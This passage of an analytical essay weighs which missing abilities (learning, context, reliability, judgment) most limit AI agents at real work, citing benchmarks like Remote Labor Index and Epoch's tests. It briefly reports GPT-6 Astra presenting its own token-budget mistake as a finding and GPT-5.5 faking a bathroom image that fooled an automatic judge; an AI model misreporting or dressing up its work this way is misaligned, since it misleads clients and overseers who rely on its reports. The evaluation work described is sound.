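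An *AI 2027* co-author replied that flexible learning had a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because AI systems would by then be speeding up AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, describes a clumsy early version in which developers train the model again every week, and later every day, partly on data from real work. Cursor's five-hour training cycle already resembles this, but it doesn't adapt the model to a single employer's wishes. Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability.

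Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". The article doesn't describe the evidence. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

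Published results up to late November 2026 don't support Douglas's claim. The best agents completed less than a quarter of the ladders in *Continual Learning Exam* and missed most of the possible improvement in *Continual Learning Bench*. Douglas didn't define "satisfying", so someone could argue that good notes and frequent retraining are enough. But agents still learn much less from experience than they could, even in tests designed to let them learn from it.

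He had made a related forecast with his colleague Trenton Bricken on Patel's podcast that reliable computer-use agents would exist by the end of 2026. A user could say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would find the receipts, chase the missing invoices and file the form. Patel doubted it in the essay and gave even odds for 2028. His date looks closer to right, since the best agents complete fewer than half of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* without a flaw.

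Patel's timeline for human-level learning changed little between his two essays. In June he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, and in December he thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. But he became less inclined to treat learning as the last obstacle. He expected that by 2030 AI companies would make significant progress on it without automating all office work, and that he would then be naming other missing abilities.

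Others think the dispute gives learning too much weight. According to Transformer, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger versions of current systems to become indistinguishable from human learners, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models would transform the economy even if they never learned on the job. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, has a more demanding standard. He says a system would have to collect its own training data from whatever happens to it, work out what problem it is solving, and absorb the result without overwriting what it knows, and he doesn't think anyone has demonstrated this.

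### The case for company context

Those who think missing company context limits agents most can point to *Era by Eon*, in which Claude Sonnet 5 answered nearly all the questions whose rules were stated explicitly but usually failed when it had to infer a fact from other records. Its general abilities were the same in both cases.

Software engineer Steve Newman compares current models to people on the first day of a job, who don't know where anything is or whom to ask and have to research every small task. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published on his blog Second Thoughts in August 2025, he writes that "everything that current models do, they do in their first hour on the job."

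The outlook for employers is better if agents mainly lack context than if they mainly lack the ability to learn, because someone could write down the few facts an agent needs and copy them to every other agent in the company. Patel expects that an AI with human-like abilities would be easier to onboard than a person because it could read all the company's messages and files in minutes. Current agents can already do the reading, but in *Era by Eon* they had trouble telling which of two similar records counted, which is partly a matter of judgment.

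### The case for reliability over long work

A small chance of an unrepaired mistake at each step adds up over thousands of steps, so an agent that is good at every part of a job could still fail at the whole. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that by OpenAI's internal figures, the company's coding agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but only 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%.

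Length seems to explain only part of this. If every hour carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. An agent that completed 46% of the shorter tasks would then complete about 21% of the longer ones, well below the actual 35%. The March figures show the same pattern, since 23% squared is about 5%. Many failures must therefore depend on the kind of task. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved, so the trend over time is also uncertain.

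At OpenAI, agents' success rates varied with the kind of task. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring model training and 72% at answering technical questions, but in only 29% at building environments for training and evaluation and 25% at writing code to run models.

### The case for judgment

The most direct evidence that judgment limits agents most comes from the research organization Epoch AI, which tested models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored the results by the standards Epoch applies to staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment.

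In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart crammed with information, whereas an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

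*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, on real work tasks. None met the standard for employees, and Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every piece of work. They had removed basic chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time and Epoch partly automates it.

OpenAI's researchers also believe they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions and assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that they credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although one pre-training specialist said an agent had suggested important ideas. People may overrate their own judgment, and another specialist was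 not at all sure the advantage would last.

A lack of judgment doesn't explain all of this evidence. Agents do worst at writing code for running models, which isn't the most open-ended work at OpenAI. "Judgment" is also too vague to help a developer decide what to repair, because setting a token budget, designing a chart and choosing a research direction may take three different abilities.

### Newman's unnamed gap

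Newman says he often names memory, continuous learning, judgment and insight as the missing pieces, but he considers all of these debatable. ChatGPT, for example, already has a form of memory. He thinks something is missing, because AI still can't do many things, but he doesn't know what it is.

He compares AI to the computer graphics he saw at conferences in the 1980s and 1990s. Each year's films added an effect, such as shadows or diffuse light, and looked wonderfully real to him. A year later he laughed at how cartoonish the hair had been. If AI is similar, people will be able to identify some of the missing capabilities only after a better model has them.

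Part of his evidence is out of date. He doubted that models could learn a really new idea from a few examples in their context window, because they couldn't solve the ARC puzzles, but GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the first version. His observation about large projects holds up better. When he finishes one piece of a program, he understands the whole problem slightly better, and twenty of these small gains may lead him to rethink his approach. If a separate agent does each piece and then discards its memories, this understanding never builds up. Learning and coherence would then be hard to separate, and developers couldn't fix either one alone.

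An unnamed gap is hard to test for, and a sceptic could keep claiming that one exists however much agents improve. But if Newman is right, a company could fix every weakness on its list and still find that the agent can't do the job, so it should test agents on whole jobs as well as on separate abilities.

### What happens when testers supply one ability

Several experiments give an agent something it lacks and measure how much its results improve. They report different kinds of scores, but the formula from *Continual Learning Bench* makes them comparable by expressing each gain as a share of the possible improvement.

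| What the testers supplied | Test and agent | Without | With | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints from a person | Trainee-Bench, GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.83 | 78% |
| The relevant stored fact | *Keep It InMind*, GPT-5 mini | 14.4% at best | 84% | 81% |
| All the missing details | *HiL-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 on databases | 39.3% | 90.7% | 85% |
| The goal, early in the work | *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, on MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 63% |
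| A hint after failure and another attempt | *Continual Learning Exam*, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 10% |
| Experience of earlier problems | *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not comparable | not comparable | 25% |

Missing information seems to matter far more than missing feedback, but the tests don't compare them evenly. In the first four rows, testers gave the agent what the missing capability would have produced, such as the right stored fact, so it no longer had to remember anything. An agent that receives feedback still has to learn from it, so a small gain may mean that learning matters little or, as Patel would say, that the agent is bad at it.

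To test learning the same way as memory, researchers would have to give the agent the skill a person acquires in six months. If Patel is right, nobody can write that skill into a prompt, so experiments of this kind favor abilities whose results fit into a few lines of text. Updating the model's weights comes closer to supplying the skill. On MetaClaw-Bench, this gave Kimi K2.5 17% of the possible improvement, though perhaps little of that came from knowledge of the workplace.

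The choice of tasks also inflates some of the gains. DolphinBench and HiL-Bench contain only tasks that agents could almost never do without the missing information, so that information was bound to look decisive. The hints in Trainee-Bench included more than facts about the company.

These experiments can show that an agent's other abilities were good enough for particular tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved most of the database tasks once it had all the details, so it rarely failed because it couldn't write the queries. The experiments can't rank the missing abilities across a job, because each one uses different tasks.

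Supplying one ability at a time can also hide its value. Suppose an agent remembers the rule about quotes in 20% of renewals, finds the right approver in 20%, and does everything else properly in 75%. It then completes 3% of the renewals without help. Supplying either ability raises this to 15%, which looks modest, but supplying both raises it to 75%. A better experiment would use one realistic job and supply the abilities separately and in combination. Seven abilities would require 128 versions of the job, though a tester could learn a good deal from just eight, one with every ability supplied and seven with a different ability left out each time.

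### Failures in the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave agents real freelance projects. The benchmark's results page, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025), describes 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and input files, and trained experts compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

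The best agent at launch in 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The highest rate on the leaderboard is now 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, followed by 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5.) Scale AI sorted the failures of the agents it first tested into four groups:

| Failure | Share of failed projects | Abilities that may have been missing |
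|---|---|---|
| Amateurish quality | 45.6% | Skill with the tools, perception, a sense of what a client would accept |
| Incomplete work, such as a video that stops early | 35.7% | Persistence, or checking the work against the brief |
| Corrupt, empty or wrong files | 17.6% | Operating the software, or opening the file to check it |
| Inconsistencies, such as a house that changes between views | 14.8% | Coherence |

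The shares add up to more than 100% because a project could fail in several ways. They measure what was wrong with the work, not why, so the last column is an interpretation. For example, a drawing may look childish because the agent can't use the drawing program or because it can't see that the drawing looks childish. The shares may also have changed since 2025.

In many of these cases, carefully checking the finished work would at least have revealed the problem. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, which developed the benchmark with Scale AI, reports that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The Center therefore added a second agent that inspects each result as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. This improved the results, though the update doesn't report by how much.

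AI judges also accept bad work. The Center built an automatic judge, adjusted it so that its overall acceptance rate matched people's on earlier models, and then tried it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25%. Even if it accepted every project that people did, people would have rejected about two thirds of the projects it passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude. To discover this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it.

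This supports Greenblatt's point that AI systems can't reliably tell whether they have done well. The weakness could affect several parts of a job at once. An agent that wrongly judges its floor plan to be fine won't repair it, ask for help or learn from the mistake.

The Center found that agents' success rate on the index stays flat or rises slightly as the time a professional needed for a task goes up. This weakens the case for reliability over long work as the main limit, because the rate would fall if longer tasks were harder for agents. Agents still can't transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled person, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

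None of the projects requires colleagues or onboarding. Scale AI left out work that needs direct contact with the client, such as tutoring, and work whose quality becomes clear only after a long time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) warns that the tasks in this benchmark and two similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't show that agents could take over a whole profession.

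Because of this omission, an agent would gain almost nothing here from perfect knowledge of its employer, a perfect memory for past conversations or excellent manners in chat. Fable 5 still failed 84% of the projects, so company context can't be the main limit on this kind of work. Patel could answer that the freelancers learned their craft from years of feedback, but developers can train that kind of skill into a model before release. The best score also rose sixfold in less than a year without any learning on the job, though better conditions contributed to the rise. Each project had a budget of $30 at launch, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours and a stronger harness.

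### Occupations, and changes since 2024

The missing capability that limits agents most almost certainly differs between occupations, because some workplaces provide help that others don't. A programmer often has tests that show whether the work is right, which partly make up for an agent's weakness at checking itself. In the Bun port, tests and an expert supervisor together made up for much of what the agents lacked. An engagement ring designer has no such tests, so the agent's eye for quality matters most. A procurement analyst works with text and simple software, which agents handle well, but depends on unwritten rules and other people's approval. A senior researcher has to choose what to study.

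Occupations also differ in how much time a person must spend making up for an agent's missing capability. A manager can set an analyst's priorities in half an hour a week, but not those of a head of procurement. Poor judgment about priorities might therefore matter little in an agent working as an analyst but make it useless as a head of procurement. Nobody has yet measured these differences by testing the same agents, with the same kinds of help, across a range of whole jobs.

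The most limiting capability has also changed over time. Trouble with the browser held agents back in TheAgentCompany, but by mid-2026 agents in *OSWorld 2.0* more typically failed by overlooking constraints and guessing carelessly. We would expect this from the calculation with four abilities, since fixing the weakest ability makes another the weakest.

Patel writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. Researchers had believed that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning would be enough. Models now have all three but have not replaced office workers on that scale. An agent doing the supplier renewals in 2024 might have got stuck in the purchasing portal. One in late 2026 would probably get through it but could still submit the packaging contract with only one quote.
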